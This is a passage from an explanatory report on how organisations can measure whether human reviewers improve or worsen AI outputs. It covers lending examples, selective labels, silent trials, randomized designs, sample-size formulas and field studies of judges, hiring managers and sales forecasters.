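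Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same calculation to judge how much time AI tools save, and calls the result the break-even defect cost. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. Dropping review at the bank saves three minutes a file and lets through 0.6 more errors per hundred files, so by the same calculation it saves time overall if an error takes less than 500 minutes to deal with.

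Time saved is a poor measure of a reviewer's value on its own, because the easiest way to save time is to stop checking. Lijo models a worker who believes the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does. If an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten hours to fix if missed, this worker appears to save about 12 minutes a task, but the organisation spends about 33 minutes more overall. A manager who tracks only review time would reward the worker for the apparent saving. These figures apply when the AI gets more than about 8.5% of drafts wrong.

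The model also gives an error rate below which checking is not worth the time, about 0.85% with these costs. But it assumes that checkers never introduce errors into correct drafts. The bank's routine cases have an error rate of 2%, so by this threshold they could look worth checking, even though review made them worse in the example. A bank using such a threshold has to account for the errors that checkers introduce.

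Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes evaluating an AI agent together with its human review, and reporting the combination's reliability, burden on reviewers and running cost. It treats the success rate of review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from that work in which two systems only 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same 76% reliability target. At three minutes a case, that is a difference of 48 hours of review per 10,000 cases.

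### Better than the officers, the AI, or both

Human added value measures how much better or worse the reviewed output is than the output of the AI alone. Researchers and vendors often make other comparisons. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review that pooled earlier experiments, distinguishes human augmentation, in which people with AI do better than people without it, from synergy, in which they also do better than the AI alone. The three measures can lead to different conclusions, as these invented error counts per 10,000 cases show.

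| | Officers alone | AI alone | AI with review | Augmentation? | Human added value | Synergy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank D | 900 | 400 | 340 | Yes | +60 | Yes |
| Bank E | 900 | 400 | 500 | Yes | −100 | No |
| Bank F | 250 | 400 | 340 | No | +60 | No |

Bank E's managers could truthfully tell the board that officers and AI together make 44% fewer errors than officers used to make, but the AI alone would have reduced errors further. At Bank F, officers working with the AI make fewer errors than the AI alone, but they would make even fewer without it. Positive human added value therefore doesn't show that a bank should use the AI.

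*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But where the experiments had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results allowed this second comparison, so more than 90% of them cannot show whether people added anything to the AI. The 0.35 figure does not measure human added value either, because in some experiments people alone did better than the AI alone.

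### Measures of appropriate reliance

Human added value measures how much review helped, but not why. Researchers who study "appropriate reliance" look at the reason by asking, roughly, whether people follow an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that a person who accepts a right answer may simply have had the same answer in mind. They therefore ask people to decide alone, show them the AI's advice, and let them decide again. They then calculate two shares from the cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ:

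- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

At the bank, low relative AI reliance would mean that officers stick to their own mistakes and so introduce errors. These officers may need to learn where the model is stronger than they are. Low relative self-reliance would mean that officers give up correct judgements when the model disagrees, and so miss errors they could have corrected. They may need to form a view before they see the draft.

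Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The participants mostly trusted themselves too much. Without explanations from the AI, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 39%, and relative self-reliance did not change significantly.

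The experiment also shows how much human added value depends on the choice of cases. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked cases so that it was right in only half. After seeing its advice without explanations, participants were right 54% of the time, 4 percentage points better than the AI. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that if they had behaved the same way on an ordinary mix of cases, they would have been right about 65% of the time, some 20 points worse than the AI. A company that tests its reviewers on a sample full of AI errors can easily overestimate how much they add.

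A bank cannot calculate these shares from its usual logs, because its officers see the draft before they form a view. It could ask them to decide first on a random sample of files, but this would take extra time, and Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may cling to their first answer once they have given it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that researchers still use several competing definitions of what to measure. Twenty of the studies used novices, and 20 asked for a human answer first, so their results may not carry over to experienced staff who start from an AI draft.

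Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of reliance mixes up two problems. They distinguish reliance loss, which occurs when people follow the AI too often or too rarely, from discrimination loss, which occurs when people follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

Suppose an officer and the model disagree on 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the model is right in 700. An officer who could always tell who was right would follow the model 700 times and make no mistakes. An officer who follows it 700 times but picks the cases at random gets about 580 right (70% of 700 plus 30% of 300), fewer than the 700 they would get by always following the model. This second officer relies on the model exactly as often as they should, so all of their roughly 420 errors are discrimination loss.

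In practice nobody can always tell when to follow the AI, so Guo and colleagues estimate the best result that an ideal decision-maker could reach with the information available. The most that collaboration could add is the gap between this result and that of the human or the AI alone, whichever is better. When they reanalysed three published experiments, this approach changed the interpretation of some results. In one experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. In another, on law-school admission questions, the original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that excess reliance accounted for very little of the loss, most of which came from following the AI in the wrong cases.

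A manager who tells officers to "trust the model less" may achieve nothing, because the officers need to know which drafts to distrust. People can also fail to use much of the good advice they receive. In an experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and unaided human decisions contained about 15%. When people saw the predictions before deciding, their decisions still contained only about 30%.

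Review can be worthwhile without perfect reliance, however. The officers in the worked example made 180 correct drafts wrong and still did better overall than the AI alone. Human added value is the better headline figure for a board, while the reliance measures are more useful to the managers who have to improve it.

### Hard cases for the definition

Some reviewers approve every draft unchanged, two days late. They neither correct errors nor introduce any, so their added value is zero before costs and negative once the bank counts their time and the customers who went elsewhere. The delay can do some good, because a fraud alert sometimes arrives within the two days, but an automatic two-day wait would give the bank the same benefit. The fair comparison is therefore with the AI plus that wait, and against that baseline these reviewers still add no value.

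A reviewer who prevents one disaster in ten years is harder to assess. For example, a faulty update could add a zero to every loan amount, and an officer could notice on the first morning and have the model stopped. The bank handles 480,000 applications in a decade, so a few corrected errors on one morning hardly change the simple count. The cost-weighted version reflects the officer's contribution much better. If the officer saved the bank $20 million, and ten years of review took 24,000 hours at $50 an hour, the review cost $1.2 million and saved about 17 times that amount.

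A board cannot learn the true frequency of such events from its own history. One disaster in ten years is compatible with a long-run rate from one every two years to one every 400. A period without disasters is not very informative either. By a standard rule that Lijo also uses, it takes about 3n clean cases to show with 95% confidence that a fault affects fewer than one case in n. For a fault that strikes once in 480,000 applications, the bank would need 30 years of records. Directors will have to rely on tests with simulated disasters, and should ask whether a cheaper safeguard would also work. An automatic cap on loan amounts would stop the extra zero, and an officer who looked at one file in fifty would notice it too, because the fault affects every file.

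If an AI performs better because it expects review, the baseline for measuring human added value is ambiguous. Suppose the model makes 400 errors when it expects an officer to check its drafts, and would make 600 otherwise. Officers then reduce the 400 to 340. Their corrections remove 60 errors, but having review at all reduces the total by 260. The bank should use 60 to judge the officers' work and 260 to decide whether to abolish review.

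Ben-Michael and colleagues have to rule out a similar effect in their bail study, so they assume that the algorithm's advice affects what an arrestee does only through the judge's decision. This would be false if the judge told the arrestee about the advice and the arrestee behaved differently as a result. Anyone who uses the AI's drafts from a review log as the AI-only baseline makes a comparable assumption, that the drafts would have been the same without review. Review could also make the drafts worse, if the people who build or maintain the model take less care because they know officers will check its work.

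The size of such effects in practice is an open question, and the bank's logs contain the 400 errors but not the 600. Even if the effects are large, full review may be unnecessary. If real checks on one file in twenty are enough to keep the model at its better level, the bank could avoid those 200 extra errors with a twentieth of the review hours.

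## How to estimate what the AI would have done without review

To count corrected and introduced errors, the bank has to know what would have happened to each customer if the model's draft had taken effect. It usually doesn't find out, because once an officer changes a draft, the customer gets the officer's decision instead of the model's.

The bank can recover what the model would have decided by saving each draft or by running the same version of the model again on the old file. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that this doesn't work for people. An officer who decided a case with the AI's help cannot decide it again as if they had never seen the draft. It is much harder to find out what the model's decision would have led to, and in lending it is often impossible.

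### Refused loans and selective labels

When a lender refuses a loan, it never learns whether the customer would have repaid it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them. "Labels" are the outcomes researchers use to grade predictions, and they are selective here because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

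D'Amour met the problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. Where the model was stricter than the loan officers, the test was easy, because the company had made the loan and had repayment records. Where the model would have lent and the officer had refused, there was no loan and therefore no record. For the bank, the four possible combinations look like this:

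| Model's draft | Officer's decision | What the bank learns later | Contribution to human added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the customer repaid | None |
| Decline | Decline | Nothing | None |
| Decline | Approve | Whether the customer repaid | Known |
| Approve | Decline | Nothing | Unknown |

Suppose officers changed 480 drafts in a quarter, turning 280 refusals into approvals and 200 approvals into refusals. Of the 280 new borrowers, 240 repay and 40 default, so the officers corrected 240 errors and introduced 40, a gain of 200. The other 200 applicants got no loan. If all of them would have defaulted, the officers corrected another 200 errors. If all of them would have repaid, the officers introduced another 200. Human added value is therefore between 0 and 400, and waiting for more repayments won't narrow the range.

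Refused applicants may be worse risks than approved ones with the same income and debts, because officers act on things the log doesn't contain, such as a payslip that looked altered. They may also be better risks, if the officers are prejudiced. An analyst who fills the gap by assuming that both groups would have repaid equally often could therefore overestimate or underestimate repayment among refused applicants.

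The missing outcomes also distort what a board sees. D'Amour notes that loan defaults, which are visible, mostly hurt the lender, while refusals of people who would have repaid, which are invisible, mostly hurt the applicants. A bank that reports only its default rate therefore leaves out the applicants' losses. According to Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, the same missing outcomes can bias an algorithm's predictions and make discrimination harder to measure.

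Many uses of AI don't have this problem. A second radiologist can reread a scan whatever the first one decided, and a programmer can test code that a reviewer rejected. Even at the bank, someone can check whether the model misread a refused applicant's payslip.

### Judging the draft and the final decision

The simplest design compares the model's draft with the final decision in the same case. Software saves the draft, the model version and the input data before an officer opens the file, and saves the final decision afterwards. People who had no part in the case then judge the draft and the decision without knowing which is which.

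A draft that the reviewer approves is the same with or without review, so it doesn't affect human added value. To measure that value, the bank therefore only has to judge the overrides. At 20 minutes each, 480 overrides take 160 hours a quarter. To estimate missed errors as well, the bank also has to judge a random sample of the approved drafts.

The design assumes that review doesn't change the drafts, and it also needs a draft that could have taken effect unchanged. When an employee works with a chatbot over several rounds, there is no single draft, so the company has to decide in advance which output to count, perhaps the first complete answer. A panel also can't judge how a delay affected the customer.

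### Running the AI silently

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the AI processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody who makes decisions sees its output. People decide as usual, and researchers later compare their decisions with the AI's output. This suits a company that has not yet introduced an AI system, or that wants to test a new version alongside the one in use.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. On held-back data from the original set, its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one, was 0.90. In the silent trial, on 523 kidneys from 150 new patients, its AUC was 0.50, which is no better than chance, and it flagged every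 kidney as obstructed.

The new patients were younger, but the model scored poorly mainly because the image files were in a different format from those used in training. Once the researchers converted the files, the score rose to about 0.85, and a retrained model scored about 0.91 on a second group of new patients. A hospital that had relied on the original test would have badly misjudged how well the AI performed without review. The silent trial revealed this without affecting anyone's treatment.

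A silent trial compares the AI alone with people alone. It doesn't show what people do with the AI's output, so it cannot by itself measure the value that reviewers add. Selective labels are still a problem if the outcome depends on the decision. The method also works less well for AI agents that take many steps, because an agent that cannot act doesn't get the results of its first step and so cannot choose a realistic second one.

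A silent trial takes computing time, staff to collect outcomes and several months of waiting, but it is much less demanding than a randomised trial. *AI as an intervention* recommends running a silent trial before a randomised one. Practice still varies, and *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for running them in health care. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, the project behind that review is now developing guidance, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

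### Skipping review at random

A company can also let the AI's decisions take effect without review in a random share of cases. This measures the AI-only baseline directly, while the other designs have to reconstruct it. It also captures effects that no panel could judge, such as customers who stay because they got an answer within a minute.

The bank would first define which files are eligible, for example top-up loans under $1,000 for existing customers. Software would pick one eligible file in ten, since a manager might pick the easy ones. The bank would count each file in the group it was originally assigned to, even if an officer stepped in later. It would also agree beforehand on the number of serious errors that would end the trial.

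The comparison assumes that officers treat the remaining files as they did before. Its results apply only to the eligible files, so success with small top-ups is weak evidence about large loans to new customers. Skipping review also means that some errors officers would have caught reach customers. If review normally corrects an error in 1.5% of files and introduces one in 0.4%, skipping it on 500 files leads to about five or six extra wrong decisions.

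A lender can also approve a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse, to see whether they repay. Slides by IBM Research (2021) treat this as an investment, in which the lender weighs the cost of bad decisions while it learns against the benefit of better decisions later. If each default loses $8,000 and each good customer pays $1,000 in interest, as in the earlier bank example, 100 such loans with 30 defaults would cost a net $170,000. The 30 borrowers who default would also be left with debts they cannot pay, which is a reason to keep the loans small.

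### Comparing reviewers who receive similar cases

Some organisations already unintentionally run something close to an experiment. If a rota sends each file to whichever officer is free, all officers get roughly the same mix of files, so differences in their results come from the officers.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between reviewers to get around selective labels. Suppose each loan officer receives 1,000 similar applications. The most lenient officer approves 900, of which 72 default, and a stricter one approves 800, of which 56 default. An analyst has the model rank the lenient officer's 900 loans by risk and removes the riskiest 100. If 40 of those defaulted, the remaining 800 loans include 32 defaults, 24 fewer than the strict officer's. The bank made all 900 loans, so it knows whether each one defaulted.

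The method gives no information about applicants whom even the most lenient officer refused. It works best when that officer handled many cases and the model would have refused most of the people that officer refused. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) used differences in leniency between New York City judges in a similar way. In one of its simulations, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

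Where officers see the AI's draft, the bank can compare officers who override it often with those who rarely do. The results of an officer who changes almost nothing are close to what the AI would have produced alone. If that officer's files turn out better than those of colleagues who override 8% of drafts, the colleagues are probably introducing more errors than they correct.

This comparison costs little because the data already exist, but it relies on strong assumptions. Files may not be assigned at random, because managers often give difficult ones to senior staff. The bank can check this by comparing applicants' incomes and debts across officers. Officers may also differ in skill, not just strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives an example with three judges who each decide whether 1,000 people were negligent, when 600 of them were. The judges find 59%,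 54% and 51% liable. The first judge is the most accurate, holding liable 570 of the negligent people and only 20 of the careful ones, while the third holds 330 and 180 liable. An analyst who sees only the overall rates cannot detect this difference in accuracy and may wrongly conclude that the first judge is simply the strictest.

### Hiding the recommendation at random

In the Dane County bail trial, a judge made every decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues recorded the algorithm's recommendation in every case, and a random draw determined whether the judge saw it. Researchers can then compare the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone.

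Researchers can estimate the difference between a judge's decisions with and without the algorithm despite the selective labels. For example, suppose a bank randomly divides 2,000 loan applicants into two equal groups. Officers without the AI approve 780 applicants in one group, of whom 730 repay and 50 default. Officers with the AI approve 800 in the other, of whom 760 repay and 40 default. Because the split was random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would repay. The officers with the AI approved 30 more of these people, so they must have refused about 30 fewer. They also made 10 fewer bad loans, so they made about 40 fewer wrong decisions. The bank can calculate this without knowing how many creditworthy applicants the officers refused in either group.

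The algorithm never decided a case alone in the trial, so its performance relative to the judge's can only be placed within a range. The ambiguous cases are those in which the algorithm would have released someone but the judge imposed cash bail. They correspond to the 200 refused applicants above. Researchers find the ends of the range by assuming first that all of these people would have behaved badly if released, and then that none would have. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the range is twice as wide as the share of ambiguous cases under D'Amour's simplified formula. Based on counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues, that share was 9.4% when the judge decided alone and 7.4% when the judge saw the recommendation. The range for the difference in error rates would therefore be about 19 percentage points wide using only the first group and 15 using only the second. Combining the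 groups narrows the range, and D'Amour notes that this gives a narrower range than comparing the algorithm with only the most lenient decision-maker.

The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. When the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation, agreement with it rose from about 70% to 76%. The judge's accuracy did not improve significantly, which a report that tracked only agreement would not have shown.

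When the outcome measured was new crime, the algorithm ordered bail unnecessarily more often than the judge, without releasing significantly fewer people who then offended. The judge was clearly better if an unnecessary bail order counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then offends. At lower weights the result was ambiguous, and the algorithm was not clearly better at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

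Researchers can also use a finished trial to evaluate an AI that was not part of it, if they can run that AI on the old cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judge. Neither result shows much about current AI, because the court's algorithm is a fixed formula that uses age and about eight facts about a person's criminal history, and Llama 3 received only the same facts. The results also don't contradict those of Kleinberg and colleagues, who built a different model for a different city.

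The method is more useful to a bank than the finding. Its main drawback is that officers must work on some files without the AI's draft, which takes longer. It gives a good estimate of whether the AI helps the officers, but only a range for whether the officers help the AI. The bank could narrow that range by asking an expert panel to judge the ambiguous refusals.

### Deciding which answer was right

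All these designs need a reference standard, which is the later outcome or independent judgement used to decide which answer was right. Outcomes arrive late and depend heavily on luck, though they seem the most objective choice. A sound loan can default because the borrower falls ill, for example. Such bad luck affects reviewed and unreviewed loans equally, but the bank needs more cases to compare them reliably. Instead of waiting two years for outcomes, the bank can use an early sign, such as a missed payment in the first three months, if it has checked that this predicted default in older loans.

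Some outcomes are themselves human decisions. In the Toronto trial, a kidney counted as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery to relieve the obstruction. An AI measured this way scores highest when it always agrees with the surgeons, even if some of the children didn't need the operation.

Where no outcome exists, a company can have two experts judge each case independently and a third settle disagreements. The experts should see only what the reviewer could have known at the time, because knowing that a loan later defaulted makes the original approval look careless. They should not come from the department that bought the AI or judge their own overrides.

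The experts must also not know which answer came from the AI, because their opinion of it would affect their scores. Someone has to remove names and timestamps, put both answers into the same format, and show them in random order. AI writing can be easy to recognize, so the company should ask the experts to guess which answer is the AI's. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

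An expert panel becomes an unreliable benchmark when the AI is more accurate than the experts. Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of yes-or-no cases and the experts in 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The experts will disagree with the model in 6.8% of cases and report that as its error rate, more than three times the true figure. The expert will be wrong in 72% of those disagreements. If reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as the experts, the panel will count errors the reviewers introduced as corrections, and review will appear most valuable where it does the most harm.

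No solution is complete, but several things help. The company can prefer evidence that doesn't rest on opinion, such as repayment, a biopsy result or whether the code runs. It can give the panel more time and information than the reviewers had, for example two hours per case and a phone call to the applicant's employer. It can also show experts the reasons for both answers and ask which ones the documents support, since experts can often recognize a correct argument they would not have found themselves. The company should report cases that remain unclear as undecided and calculate human added value both ways.

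### How many cases the comparison needs

Small studies often find no difference simply because they are small. Statisticians usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. If the two error rates really differ by the stated amount, the study will detect this four times out of five, and if they don't differ, it will raise a false alarm one time in twenty. For two separate groups with error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each is roughly

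n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The bank handles 48,000 applications a year. If it could use all of them, the formula gives these results:

| Rates to tell apart | Cases per group | Time to collect both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12% and 4.5% | about 210 | less than a week |
| 2.0% and 3.1% | about 3,200 | seven weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | about 470,000 | 20 years |

Good AI systems are harder to evaluate than poor ones because the differences to be measured are smaller. At similar error rates, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. A single company probably won't have enough cases to measure rare harms. By the earlier rule for clean records, seeing no serious harm in 3,000 unreviewed cases rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, which could still mean 48 serious harms a year. The bank can learn more by counting near misses,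 pooling data with other lenders or testing the system on deliberately dangerous cases.

Judging both versions of the same case takes far fewer. With two separate groups, one may happen to contain more difficult applicants, and the study has to be large enough to average this out. With two versions of one file the applicant is the same, so the only uncertainty comes from decisions that changed between right and wrong. The number of files needed is then roughly

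n = 7.85 × (share corrected + share introduced) ÷ (share corrected − share introduced)²

If officers correct errors in 1.5% of files and introduce them in 0.4%, they reduce an error rate of 3.1% to 2.0%. Detecting this takes about 1,200 files, compared with 6,400 in the two groups combined. Officers will have changed only a few dozen of the 1,200, and the panel only has to judge those. The bank needs more files if officers change more decisions. For example, if they correct errors in 2.5% of files and introduce them in 1.4%, the error rate falls by the same amount, but the bank needs about 2,500 files. Because the panel judges so few decisions, a handful of mistakes can reverse the result, so the bank should collect more than the minimum.

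The formulas treat every case as independent, which is often wrong. The 523 kidneys in Toronto came from 150 children, and one officer's habits affect all the loans that officer handles. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of files per officer and ρ measures how alike one officer's files are. If each officer is assigned to a single group, with 600 files per officer and a ρ of just 0.01, the study needs seven times as many files. The bank can avoid most of this increase by randomizing files instead of officers, so that each officer's habits affect both groups equally.

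### When a company should not skip review

Skipping review at random for an experiment may be illegal. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people, such as some loan refusals. The EU's AI Act also calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. A bank should therefore get legal advice before the trial.

Even where a trial that skips human review is legal, it matters who bears the risk. An unreviewed top-up loan that the bank can cancel the next day is very different from an unreviewed bail decision or cancer scan. The ethical case for a trial is strongest when nobody knows whether review helps, because review may also be harming people by introducing errors. But if a mistake could damage someone's health or take away their freedom, uncertainty about the average benefit of review doesn't justify removing the only person who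 might notice the mistake.

A bank can reduce the risk by skipping review only for approvals. An officer would still check every refusal, and the bank would bear most of the loss from wrongly approving a small loan. The bank could also let the AI's decision take effect and have an officer check it within two days, as long as the bank can still reverse it. This measures delayed review rather than no review.

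If neither is acceptable, the company can judge saved drafts, run the AI silently or hide its recommendation at random, since a person still makes every decision. These designs also need approval. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says to expect ethics board review for silent trials in US hospitals, usually by a faster route. The evaluation in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* hid the AI's output from radiologists in England's National Health Service. Because it did not change patients' care, local governance teams could approve it as a service evaluation.

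Hiding the AI's output during a silent trial can harm patients when that output is right. If the AI flags a tumour that the radiologist missed, and researchers read the result six months later, the patient has lost six months of possible treatment. Before the trial starts, the organisers should decide who looks at urgent findings, how soon, and when that person must break the blinding to warn the doctor.

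## Where people improved on AI and where they made results worse

Many experiments have compared people, an AI, and the two together on the same task. On average, people with an AI did better than people without one. But when the AI alone did better than people alone, adding people tended to make the AI's results worse. Studies of judges, hiring managers and sales planners mostly found the same pattern, although some people and some kinds of cases were clear exceptions.

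### Experiments that tested people, AI and both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The researchers started from 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported results for people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy or quality, so the researchers converted each comparison into Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

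In the average experiment, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

A company that already uses an AI can learn more by separating the tasks where the AI was stronger from those where people were stronger. Where the AI was stronger, people working with it did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, so human added value was negative. Where people were stronger, people working with the AI did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, so they must have beaten the AI alone by more than that.

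One of the pooled papers shows the contrast well because it used the same interface, the same participant pool and equally accurate AIs for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Human added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 points |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

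Results also depended on the type of task. When people chose between fixed options, as a loan officer does, the person and the AI together did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the two together did 0.19 better. Only 34 results came from creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. The researchers think creative work contains routine parts that an AI can fill in, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each did the whole job. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on.

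Other features made no significant difference on average, including whether the AI explained its answer, whether it stated its confidence, and what kind of people took part. A bank therefore can't assume that review will improve results just because its model gives reasons or its officers are professionals.

Results varied widely around the averages. Almost 98% of that variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, and the factors the researchers examined explained only some of those differences. About 85% of the results concerned decisions, and the participants ranged from doctors to students and online crowd workers. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination of people and AI, because in a small experiment luck helps determine which of the two scores higher alone, and the combination then has to beat that higher score.

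*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. But the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues again found a loss for generative AI, of 0.35 standard deviations, so the losses do not appear to have gone away. They may not have grown, since the confidence intervals of the two reviews overlap.

### Overrides in courts and companies

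Experiments usually last about an hour and use tasks that researchers chose. Studies of working organisations avoid both problems, but the best ones cover older statistical models. None of the tools below is a language model, and most worked from a short list of facts or past sales. These studies are therefore better evidence of how people use the power to override a tool than of how well people would perform compared with current AI.

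*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. A points system used facts such as age and past convictions to score the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

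A strict judge will often override a lenient algorithm, even if both rank defendants in the same order of risk. To separate skill from strictness, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 83% with the lowest risk scores. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

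The judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points. This was an increase of about 15%, or roughly 750 people across the whole sample. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

A court administrator could not have found these successful judges in the usual records. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, and for similar-looking defendants, and they had similar years of experience. The one notable difference was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The researchers could estimate the size of the group but not who belonged to it, because the figures for most individual judges were too imprecise.

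The result also depends on estimating how detained defendants would have behaved if released. If the researchers had assumed the best or the worst about all of them, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. But several other estimation methods and different definitions of misconduct gave similar results.

The judge in the Dane County trial did better against an algorithm than the judges Angelova and colleagues studied, partly because the Dane County algorithm was too harsh. Angelova and colleagues designed their study to remove such differences in strictness, so the two studies don't contradict each other. A bank would want to know whether its officers rank applicants better than the model does and whether the model's cut-off is in the right place.

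Hiring managers who overruled a test also tended to get worse results. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore it. Introducing the test made new workers stay about 25% longer, which was valuable to these employers because their median worker left after 99 days.

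The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour rating went unhired. Among 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% to 7% shorter stays, even when the researchers compared managers who worked at the same location and had similar applicants.

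This doesn't prove that the typical exception was a mistake, since a manager who made a few good exceptions would also look better than one who made many bad ones. Stronger evidence comes from applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month. Among them, greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, which could be chance.

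In the six companies with data on output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that managers had accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers. The researchers did not observe job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which the green applicants had turned the job down. The managers also rarely supervised the people they hired and had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

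Two field experiments at spare parts retailers had opposite results. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that merchants who overrode a data-driven tool reduced profit by 5.77%. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that merchants' changes to the sales forecasts used by an inventory algorithm raised profit by 4.92% compared with full automation.

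One possible reason is that the merchants in the second experiment supplied information and left the final calculation to the machine. But neither experiment compared the two arrangements, so differences between the tools, merchants or products could also explain the results.

The gain in the second experiment, which covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, was very uneven. The tenth of products with the highest gross margins produced about two thirds of the total benefit, and the top fifth produced nearly all of it. In three of the lower tenths, the merchants' changes slightly reduced profit. Among established products, merchants changed 79% of the low-margin forecasts and 82% of the high-margin ones, so their override rates were almost no help in identifying where they added value.

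### Forecast value added

Sales forecasting already has a standard way to score human changes against a machine's answer. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, defines forecast value added as the change in a performance measure that results from one step, or one person, in the forecasting process. For each product and period, a company needs the machine's forecast, the final forecast and actual sales. For a planner's changes, the calculation is:

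forecast value added = error of the machine's forecast − error of the final forecast

Suppose the software predicts sales of 600 units, a planner raises the forecast to 650, and the company sells 580. The software was off by 20 units, or 3.4% of sales, and the planner by 70 units, or 12.1%. The planner's change therefore has a forecast value added of −8.6 percentage points. A forecast the planner leaves alone scores zero. Forecast value added is human added value for a numerical output, and it is easier to measure than human added value in lending because sales figures arrive within weeks whether or not anyone changed the forecast.

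Companies usually average the percentage errors over many products and list the steps in order. Gilliland gives this sample report:

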